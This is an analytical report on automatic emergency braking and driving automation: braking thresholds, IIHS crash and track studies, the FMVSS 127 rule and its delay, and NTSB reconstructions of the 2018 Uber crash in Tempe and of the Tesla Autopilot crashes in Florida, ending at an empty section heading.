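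From the tracker's estimates, the system calculates how long it would take the car to reach the object if nothing changed:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 miles an hour, or 11.2 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. The pedestrian is walking across the road, so the car closes the gap at its own speed, and the time to collision is 20 / 11.2, or 1.8 seconds. Suppose also that the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up pressure and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. The car travels 3.4 metres during the delay and another 7.8 metres before it stops, a total of 11.2 metres. The system must therefore start braking at least 1.0 second before the collision would occur, which leaves it 0.8 seconds to decide.

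AEB systems also warn the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration, ideally well before they brake. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need the warning 2.5 seconds before the collision, when the pedestrian was still 28 metres away. In this example the warning comes too late, so only automatic braking can prevent the collision. If the driver brakes too gently, the system adds braking force.

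At higher speeds, the decision to brake has to come earlier. The table assumes the same brakes and a pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres per second and would be hit by the middle of the car.

| Speed | Latest time to collision for braking | Distance to the pedestrian | Pedestrian's distance from the point of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 1.0 s | 11 m | 1.4 m |
| 35 mph | 1.3 s | 20 m | 1.8 m |
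| 45 mph | 1.6 s | 31 m | 2.2 m |

At 45 miles an hour, the system has to brake for a pedestrian who is still 1.3 metres outside the car's path, taking half the car's width as about 0.9 metres, and who may be about to stop at the kerb. Even if the detector never missed anyone, the system would still have to predict what the pedestrian will do next.

### Braking for nothing

If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver is no worse off than without AEB, unless they have come to rely on it. Needless braking, however, creates a new danger, because when a car stops suddenly, the one behind may run into it. Carmakers therefore have reason to set the threshold for braking high enough to limit false alarms.

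The cost rule for spam filters applies here with one addition, the chance that the driver will deal with the danger. Let p be the probability that the car will hit someone if nobody reacts, and q the chance that the driver won't avoid the collision. Let the collision be H times as bad as a needless stop. Automatic braking is worthwhile when

pqH > 1 − p,  that is, when  p > 1 / (1 + qH)

Well before the collision, an attentive driver will nearly always act, so q might be 0.01. With H = 1,000, the system should then brake only if p is above 9 percent. A second or so before impact, with the driver's foot still off the brake, q might be 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.2 percent. Waiting gives the system more information about both the pedestrian and the driver, so it is better to brake late. But the table shows that the system can't wait as long at higher speeds.

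Real emergencies are also very rare. Motor vehicles in the United States killed 6,272 pedestrians in 2019 and injured about 76,000 more. The country had about 229 million licensed drivers that year, which works out to about one casualty for every 2,800 years of one person's driving. If AEB braked needlessly once every ten years for each driver, there would be about 280 needless stops for every pedestrian killed or injured.

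It is hard to find out how often AEB brakes needlessly. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* describes an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks that NHTSA opened in May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. The investigation was still active in November 2026. The complaints can't be converted to a rate without the number of trucks and the miles they drove, and many drivers never complain to a regulator. Truckers have also told the government about false alarms caused by overpass shadows or by guardrails on curves. These cases show ways AEB can fail, but they involve heavy trucks, whose stopping distance varies with the load, so they don't show how often it fails in cars.

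### The crash records

The best evidence that pedestrian AEB works comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars with and without the system, using models on which it was optional, so the two groups were otherwise much the same.

She compared cars with and without AEB in two ways. The first method used pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. The second used the ratio of pedestrian crashes to crashes of a type that the system shouldn't affect. If the equipped cars had 75 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 crashes of the unaffected type, and the others had 100, the risk would be about 25 percent lower with AEB. The second method needs no record of mileage, since a group that drives more should have more crashes of both types.

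Depending on the method, pedestrian crashes were 25 to 27 percent less frequent with AEB, and those causing injury were 29 to 30 percent less frequent. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), the study covered nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Cicchino had details of the conditions for nearly 650 of them.

| Condition | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
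|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | −33% |
| Night, without streetlights | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | −32% |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | −34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
| Car turning | No reduction |

People who pay extra for a safety feature may also drive more carefully. Cicchino adjusted for the drivers' age and sex and the quality of the headlights, but no such adjustment can remove every difference between the buyers. Careful driving is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because careful buyers would presumably be careful on dark roads too. The result for dark roads is less certain than the overall one because it is based on only part of the 650 crashes, so a small benefit there could have gone undetected.

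According to IIHS, three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. Many of these happen under streetlights, where AEB worked as well as by day, but the study found no benefit on unlit roads at night. It also found none at high speed, where deaths are more likely. A system that prevents a quarter of all pedestrian crashes may therefore prevent a considerably smaller share of the deaths.

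The night-time result is a measured case of correlated errors. Drivers are worse at seeing people in the dark, and these systems seem to have been worse at detecting them too, so the backup helped least at night, when drivers needed it most.

### Eight cars in the dark

Track tests support this explanation. IIHS drove eight small SUVs towards a pedestrian dummy in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low beams. For most of them, performance fell enough to lower a top daytime rating of "superior" to "advanced" with high beams and "basic" with low beams.

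The exception was a Volkswagen Taos that used only radar, which did about as well in the dark as in daylight but was the worst of the eight in daylight. The two best cars at night combined camera and radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than two that had only cameras. Adding radar can clearly help, but these results suggest that much depends on how the software uses it. Good headlights didn't reliably help either. A Toyota C-HR with poor headlights beat all the other cars on low beams.

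IIHS then began rating cars at night. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* lists four 2022 models with the top rating, including the Toyota Camry and the Ford Mustang Mach-E. In several of the tests, the cars that got no credit barely slowed or didn't slow at all before hitting the dummy. Carmakers have responded to such ratings before. In 2019, when IIHS made good pedestrian braking a condition of its main safety awards, only one in five of the vehicles it tested had a superior system. Two years later, nearly half the systems were superior.

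### Reflective clothing

The dummy in the standard test wears a black shirt and blue trousers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a test that varied the clothing. Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 miles an hour towards an adult dummy crossing the track in black, white, a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, like those on a road worker's outfit. The table gives the average reduction in speed on low beams. The brightest lighting tested, 20 lux, is the level federally recommended for crosswalks.

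| Car | Added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
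| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of all runs and the Mazda in 88 percent, while the Subaru hit it once. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, which make a walking figure easy for a human driver to recognise. David Kidd, who led the study, thought the moving strips probably confused the sensors, but IIHS doesn't know why.

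Some of the other results are just as odd. With the dummy in white, for example, the Honda slowed less under 20 lux than under 10. An average speed reduction of 50 percent could mean that the car hit the dummy at half speed in every run, or that it stopped in half the runs and did not slow in the others. But an average of zero means that the car did not slow in any run, so the detector's errors, or whatever else caused the failure, lasted through the whole approach, as in the invented example of a pedestrian whom a detector misses in every image.

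The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's earlier night test. That rating was correct for a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers, but it didn't reveal the system's problem with a dummy in a reflective jacket. A buyer could hardly have guessed that problem existed, because clothing that helps human drivers see pedestrians seems likely to help a camera too.

Three models are too few to tell how common the problem is. In a newer test by the motoring organisation AAA, the effects of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. AAA also found a large improvement overall. At night, the systems it tested in 2019 never avoided the pedestrian, while those it tested in 2025 did so 60 percent of the time. According to the article, this means that AEB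 is now greatly reducing night-time crashes. That may well be true, but a track test can't establish it. Finding out would require repeating Cicchino's study with recent models, because her result for dark roads came from older cars and may no longer hold.

Kidd called AEB "amazing" in an interview with Streetsblog USA (2025), but also "nascent technology that's not going to respond to everything". He still advises pedestrians to wear reflective clothing so that human drivers can see them.

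### What the US rule demands

In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market promised to make low-speed AEB standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. They largely kept the promise, but it covered only speeds up to about 25 miles an hour and certain rear-end crashes. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to set a minimum standard. The result, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, or FMVSS 127, has these main requirements for cars and light trucks:

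- The system must warn and brake for vehicles ahead at speeds from about 6 to 90 miles an hour, and for pedestrians from about 6 to 45.
- In NHTSA's track tests the car must not touch the test vehicle or dummy at all. The tests go up to 62 miles an hour for vehicles ahead, and those with pedestrians include darkness.
- The car must pass two tests for needless braking.
- It must detect faults in the system, including blocked sensors, and tell the driver.

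NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. The original deadline was 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

The carmakers objected mainly to the ban on contact. Their association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that only one vehicle in NHTSA's tests of 2023 models had avoided contact at every speed in every scenario, and that even this one had failed some runs in the hardest condition. NHTSA replied in November 2024, in a notice also titled *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), that this vehicle cost less than the average new car and that its maker hadn't designed it for the new standard. Systems were also improving fast. In an IIHS test with a stationary vehicle at 43.5 miles an hour, the share of models that avoided contact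 in every run had risen from 10 to 56 percent in one model year. The law also allows NHTSA to demand more than existing cars can do, to push the technology forward.

The Alliance also complained about variation from run to run. NHTSA's research on three vehicles had found differences of at least 0.15 seconds in the time to collision at which the brakes came on. A car at 25 miles an hour that brakes 0.15 seconds after the last possible moment still hits the pedestrian at about 12 miles an hour. A maker who wants to pass every run has to make the car brake slightly earlier, which means more false alarms. NHTSA answered that the rule doesn't prescribe when to brake, and that makers are responsible for differences between their own cars.

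NHTSA rejected some carmakers' request to pass a car that avoided contact in, say, five runs out of seven. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten would pass that test 97 percent of the time, but would complete all seven runs without contact only 48 percent of the time. The agency also refused to allow contact below about 6 miles an hour, or a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off.

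John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called this "a disastrous decision" that would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", as National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports. His prediction has some basis in physics, at least at high speed. Suppose a driver can swerve 2 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds, a time that hardly depends on speed. At 25 miles an hour, the system can wait until just before the driver's last chance to swerve. At 50 miles an hour, with the brakes in the earlier example, it has to start braking 1.7 seconds before a collision with a stationary car, when a driver who means to change lanes still has 0.8 seconds before needing to swerve. Some drivers will get hard braking they didn't need.

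### The proposed delay

In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the following month so that the new administration could reconsider the rule. NHTSA also postponed adding pedestrian braking to its consumer safety ratings from the 2026 to the 2027 model year. Carmakers had complained that the agency hadn't published its pedestrian test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

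On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for FMVSS 127 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers to 2032. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models couldn't consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. In its formal notice, which Land Line quotes, the agency worried that carmakers might be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles. Two years earlier it had been confident that carmakers could comply by 2029.

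This was only a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after publication, so the 2029 deadline still stood at the end of 2026. NHTSA also asked for data on false-positive braking and its dangers, which suggests that the regulator doesn't have good figures either.

Bozzella welcomed the proposal but wanted changes to the standard. According to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, he said that without those changes cars would brake unpredictably and makers might withdraw some models. *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), from the safety campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls the delay unnecessary because 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. This argument is weak, because having some form of AEB is much easier than avoiding all contact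 in the dark. The group makes a better point when it asks why the government is delaying automatic braking while speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on such braking.

The delay does harm, but the number of lives lost isn't simply 362 for each of the two years, because new cars replace old ones slowly and carmakers may keep improving their systems without a deadline.

### From backup to driver

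AEB prevents injuries even though its detectors still fail in fairly ordinary conditions. The Honda in the clothing test could hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and still be safer with AEB than without it, because a backup system only has to succeed in some of the cases where the driver has failed.

A system that replaced the driver would also have to succeed in the cases that drivers now handle themselves. Suppose that people step into the path of cars 10,000 times, and that drivers avoid hitting all but 10 of them. A backup that prevents 27 percent of those collisions leaves about 7. If the same system worked alone and stopped in time in 95 percent of the 10,000 cases, which would be respectable on a test track, it would hit 500 people. We can't estimate the system's real success rate without a driver from Cicchino's 27 percent, because her study covers only crashes that happened with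 a driver at the wheel. Her figure also includes any crashes that drivers avoided because of a warning.

The threshold would also have to change. Without a driver, q is 1 from the start, and with H = 1,000 the system should act as soon as the probability of a collision exceeds 0.1 percent, instead of 9 percent. With the sensors and software of an ordinary AEB system, this lower threshold would cause a great many needless stops. A driverless car can avoid some of them by slowing gently and early, which AEB leaves to the driver, but it also needs a better detector and better predictions of what pedestrians will do.

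AEB's success is a good reason to put it in every car with a human driver. For cars without a human driver, the relevant evidence is their own crash record, which IIHS has also begun to study. When Uber tested its self-driving software in a Volvo on public roads, it disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was in control.

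## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, an Uber employee in the driver's seat, was responsible for watching the road and taking over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, obtained the car's data and published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

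The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. These sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software tracked her until the car hit her, but it never labelled her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 miles an hour. Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand kerb. The table follows the NTSB's timeline. The last column, calculated from the NTSB's speeds and distances, shows the steady deceleration that would have stopped the car before it reached her.

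| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Nothing | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Nothing | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Nothing | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Nothing | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Standing still or along the left lane | Nothing | 2.8 to 3.9 |
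| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Nothing | 4.1 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Nothing | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her on the right | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Began a one-second delay before any emergency braking | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Too late |
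| 0.02 | | | Operator turned the wheel, which switched the system off | |
| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph | |

The car slowed by a few miles an hour before the impact only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

Fairly gentle braking 3.9 seconds before impact would have been enough. When the software detected the emergency, the car needed to brake at 8.4 m/s² to stop in time, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². Police tests found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road, so full braking might just have stopped it even then, if the brakes had acted instantly.

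### New label, no history

The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal assigned according to its label. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, so it treated the object as standing still. It also gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, as long as it kept the label "pedestrian".

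Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position doesn't show speed or direction, so after each change the software treated Herzberg as an object that had just appeared in the road.

The NTSB's measurements allow a rough estimate of what the software could have predicted from the positions it discarded. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and about 20 feet from it at 3.9 seconds, when she had just entered the left lane. She had walked 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second. The left lane was 4.1 metres wide. At that speed, she would enter the car's lane 2.4 seconds after the second position and leave it after 4.7 seconds. The car would arrive after 3.7 to 3.9 seconds, while she was still in its lane. Extending a straight line through the two positions was enough to predict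 the collision while gentle braking could still prevent it. The estimate is consistent with her being partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

At that point the software had just relabelled Herzberg "other" and planned to pass her on the right. She was walking to the right, so the plan, though reasonable for a stationary object, would have steered the car towards where she was heading, and three tenths of a second later it no longer worked.

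In the earlier example of a detector that examines ten images of one pedestrian, scattered errors did little harm because the next image corrected them. In Uber's software, they could do more harm than lasting errors. Suppose two detectors each label eight images out of ten correctly. One is wrong in the first two images and right in the next eight, which is plenty for measuring speed. The other is wrong in the third and seventh images, so the label changes four times and the software never has more than three positions to work with. Even a detector that called Herzberg a bicycle in every image would have let the software keep a record of her moving across the road.

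The software had no "crossing the road" goal for people away from crosswalks, although Uber knew that people cross there. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber had used motorised dummies on a closed course to train the operators, who were the human fallback, for these encounters.

### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency the software held back its braking for one second, while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because the software's false alarms would otherwise have caused extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

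According to the NTSB's timeline, the software alerted the operator only after the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead describes the alert and the delay as simultaneous.

If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the car just slowed gradually. A slightly more dangerous situation could therefore make the car brake far less. The rule ignored how severe a collision would be, though a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact.

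The delay accounts for only part of the impact speed. By a rough calculation, if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 miles an hour. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full permitted force. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 miles an hour. Only an earlier prediction would have given the car a comfortable margin.

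The delay made sense if an attentive operator was about to act. In the cost rule for emergency braking, this is the case where q, the chance that the driver won't avoid the collision, is small. But Uber's software didn't measure whether the operator was watching, so it waited just as long when the operator was distracted.

### Volvo's emergency braking

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, gives two reasons the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off when Uber's software took control. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between two conflicting commands.

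Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 runs, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

These results may be optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and a drop from about 43 miles an hour to under 10 is larger than the system's maximum reduction for a pedestrian, which the NTSB gives as 28 miles an hour. But the British testing organisation Thatcham Research recreated the scene on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The ordinary safety system would probably have saved Herzberg's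 life, or at least given her a better chance.

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. The two systems then ran together. Uber could have removed these technical obstacles before testing at 45 miles an hour.

### The operator

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera inside the car showed that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds, so it covered nearly the whole period in which the software was changing Herzberg's label.

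Footage from the car makes the road look very dark and shows Herzberg for only about two seconds. Investigators who visited at the same time of night found that people could see considerably better than the camera. In a police re-enactment, an officer driving the same car at 5 miles an hour could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That officer knew what to look for, but the NTSB estimated, more cautiously, that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

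Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make recording easier, so that it could put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. A second person might have spotted Herzberg and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television unnoticed.

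The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that automation "performs remarkably well most of the time and therein lies the problem". Improving the software can therefore make the operator a less reliable backup, just as someone with a very good spam filter may stop checking the junk folder.

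Uber's cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The company kept no record of checks that found nothing wrong, so it couldn't calculate how common violations were. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

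### Blame and probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there. Herzberg's blood contained a level of methamphetamine that strongly indicated impairment.

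Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this ranking inexplicable. He argues that if a loss of vigilance is inevitable after so many uneventful trips, it makes little sense to treat the person who lost it as the main cause and the company that relied on her as a secondary one. The NTSB's own evidence largely supports him, since the agency concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation. But the operator went beyond daydreaming by watching a show, which she knew was against the rules, and many people in her position would not have done that. The company's choices matter more to anyone designing the next test programme, because a company can change them for every car at once.

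Streetsblog USA (2019) reports that prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber or its officials, and that the company quickly reached a settlement.

### Would a better test score have saved her?

The causes fall into five kinds, and a higher score on an object-detection benchmark would have helped directly with only one of them.

| Kind of cause | What went wrong | Would a better detector score have fixed it? |
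|---|---|---|
| Perception | Labels kept changing and were never "pedestrian" | Perhaps, if the labels had also become stable |
| Prediction | New labels erased earlier positions, and no crossing was expected away from crosswalks | No, though stable labels would have hidden the fault |
| System design | Delayed and limited braking, with Volvo's system off | No |
| Supervision | One operator, who was looking at a phone | No, and fewer errors might have made her less attentive |
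| Company safety practice | No safety division, no formal safety plan, few checks on operators | No |

If the detector had consistently labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from the start, the software could have measured her speed and predicted her path, which would probably have prevented the crash. But a benchmark made of separate photographs doesn't measure whether a detector keeps the same label from one moment to the next. A developer could raise the score substantially and still have a detector whose labels kept changing for a person half hidden behind a bicycle.

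Better prediction could also have made up for the poor labels. The car measured Herzberg's position well, and it didn't need to classify her correctly to avoid her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. This version labelled Herzberg correctly from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but the new version had both better labels and better prediction, and the simulation doesn't show how much each contributed. Uber also tested the software on the crash its engineers had studied most closely, which is a bit like testing a spam filter on its training messages.

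Uber's driving record was also a poor guide to safety. Its test cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect human drivers to cause about 0.006 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths on the route before the crash was almost no evidence that the cars were as safe as people. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, which could easily have reassured the company.

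### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. It put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber reported that these braking changes didn't increase false alarms, but tests at 25 miles an hour can't show that the same would be true at 45.

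The NTSB made six recommendations. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives closing dates for two of them.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before road testing, and evaluate it | NHTSA declined to require it in 2020; no closing date listed |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing risk, and have experts review it | No closing date listed |
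| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to require the same | Closed in December 2020 |
| Uber | Finish setting up a company-wide system for managing safety | Closed in April 2024 |

The NTSB can close a recommendation without the recipient having carried it out, and by 2024 another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit.

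In its reply to the NTSB, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to judge the safety of such systems from a self-assessment, and that voluntary publication was the quickest way to make progress. The lack of an agreed measure was a real difficulty, but the NTSB had also asked whether companies were adequately monitoring their operators. A regulator can check for a second operator or an attention camera without measuring how well the software drives.

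Pennsylvania's transport department told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced its 2018 testing guidance. For tests above 25 miles an hour, the guidance calls for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. According to BTW Media, Arizona has since passed rules on notification and certification, but the rules still depend largely on companies' own statements. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still lists no federal requirement for managing safety risks when companies test automated cars on public roads.

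## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla relies on its customers to watch the road, a job that Uber paid and trained its operator to do. Customers can switch on one of two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot, which reached customers in 2015, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also stops at traffic lights, turns at junctions and follows a route through a city. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver has to supervise constantly.

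### From written rules to imitation

Early versions of Autopilot combined a camera with radar. A trained neural network found lane markings and vehicles in the images, and hand-written programs controlled steering and braking. Tesla began to drop the radar in mid-2021. *Article 39*, Tesla's submission to European regulators, describes the current FSD hardware as eight cameras covering all directions and a computer Tesla designed.

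Tesla has also changed how the car makes driving decisions. Version 12, which reached most American users in early 2024, replaced most of the hand-written driving rules with a network trained largely end to end. Such a network learns from recordings of people driving to turn camera images into a path for the car to follow. Suppose a human driver moved 0.5 metres left to pass a cyclist, but the network's path for the same images moves only 0.1 metres left. If the loss is the squared difference, it is 0.4², or 0.16, and training adjusts the weights so that the path moves further left next time.

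With an end-to-end network, engineers don't have to write a rule for passing cyclists or decide whether a woman pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Uber's self-driving software discarded an object's history each time it relabeled the object. That defect depended on a hand-off between separate programs, which an end-to-end network may not have.

Learning by imitation also has weaknesses. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a low average loss can again hide poor results in rare situations. The training examples also come mostly from positions that human drivers reached. If a few small errors carry the car to the edge of its lane, the images no longer resemble those examples, and the next error may be larger. Engineers also have less to inspect when something goes wrong than investigators had with the Uber car. Those investigators could list the car's labels and predicted paths to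 a tenth of a second because separate programs had produced them.

### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, an oncoming truck turned left across the lanes of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car drove under the truck's semitrailer. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was behind the car. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car was going 74 mph in a 65 mph zone and didn't brake before or during the collision.

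The car's records contain no sign that its software detected the truck, as either a moving vehicle or a stationary obstacle. Autopilot therefore didn't slow the car, the collision warning didn't sound and the emergency braking didn't start. Tesla hadn't designed these systems to recognise a vehicle crossing the car's path. All three depended on the same sensors, so the collision warning and emergency braking couldn't serve as a backup when Autopilot missed a crossing vehicle.

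The driver didn't react either. His last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 miles an hour, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, but damage left the results for two devices inconclusive, so nobody knows what he was looking at.

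Tesla told drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use the steering function only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The software enforced much less. Above 45 miles an hour, it waited one to five minutes before showing a warning to hold the wheel. At 74 miles an hour, a car covers more than six miles in five minutes. If the driver ignored the warning, a chime followed, then a louder one, and eventually the car stopped. The Williston driver got seven visual warnings and six first chimes, and each time he touched the wheel before the second chime, presumably because he had learned how little the system required.

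The road also did not match the manual's description, because trucks and cars could cross it at junctions. But it had a median, so the software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 miles an hour.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. NHTSA's inquiry into 43,781 cars, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), closed in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

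Tesla had by then shortened the wait for the first warning at highway speeds to two minutes, or three behind another vehicle. After three warnings, the steering function switched off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the driver. CFJC Today's *NTSB* (2019) calls the crash strikingly similar to the earlier one in Florida. The truck was crossing at about 11 miles an hour, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, and again neither the driver nor the system stopped the car.

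### Why better software gets less supervision

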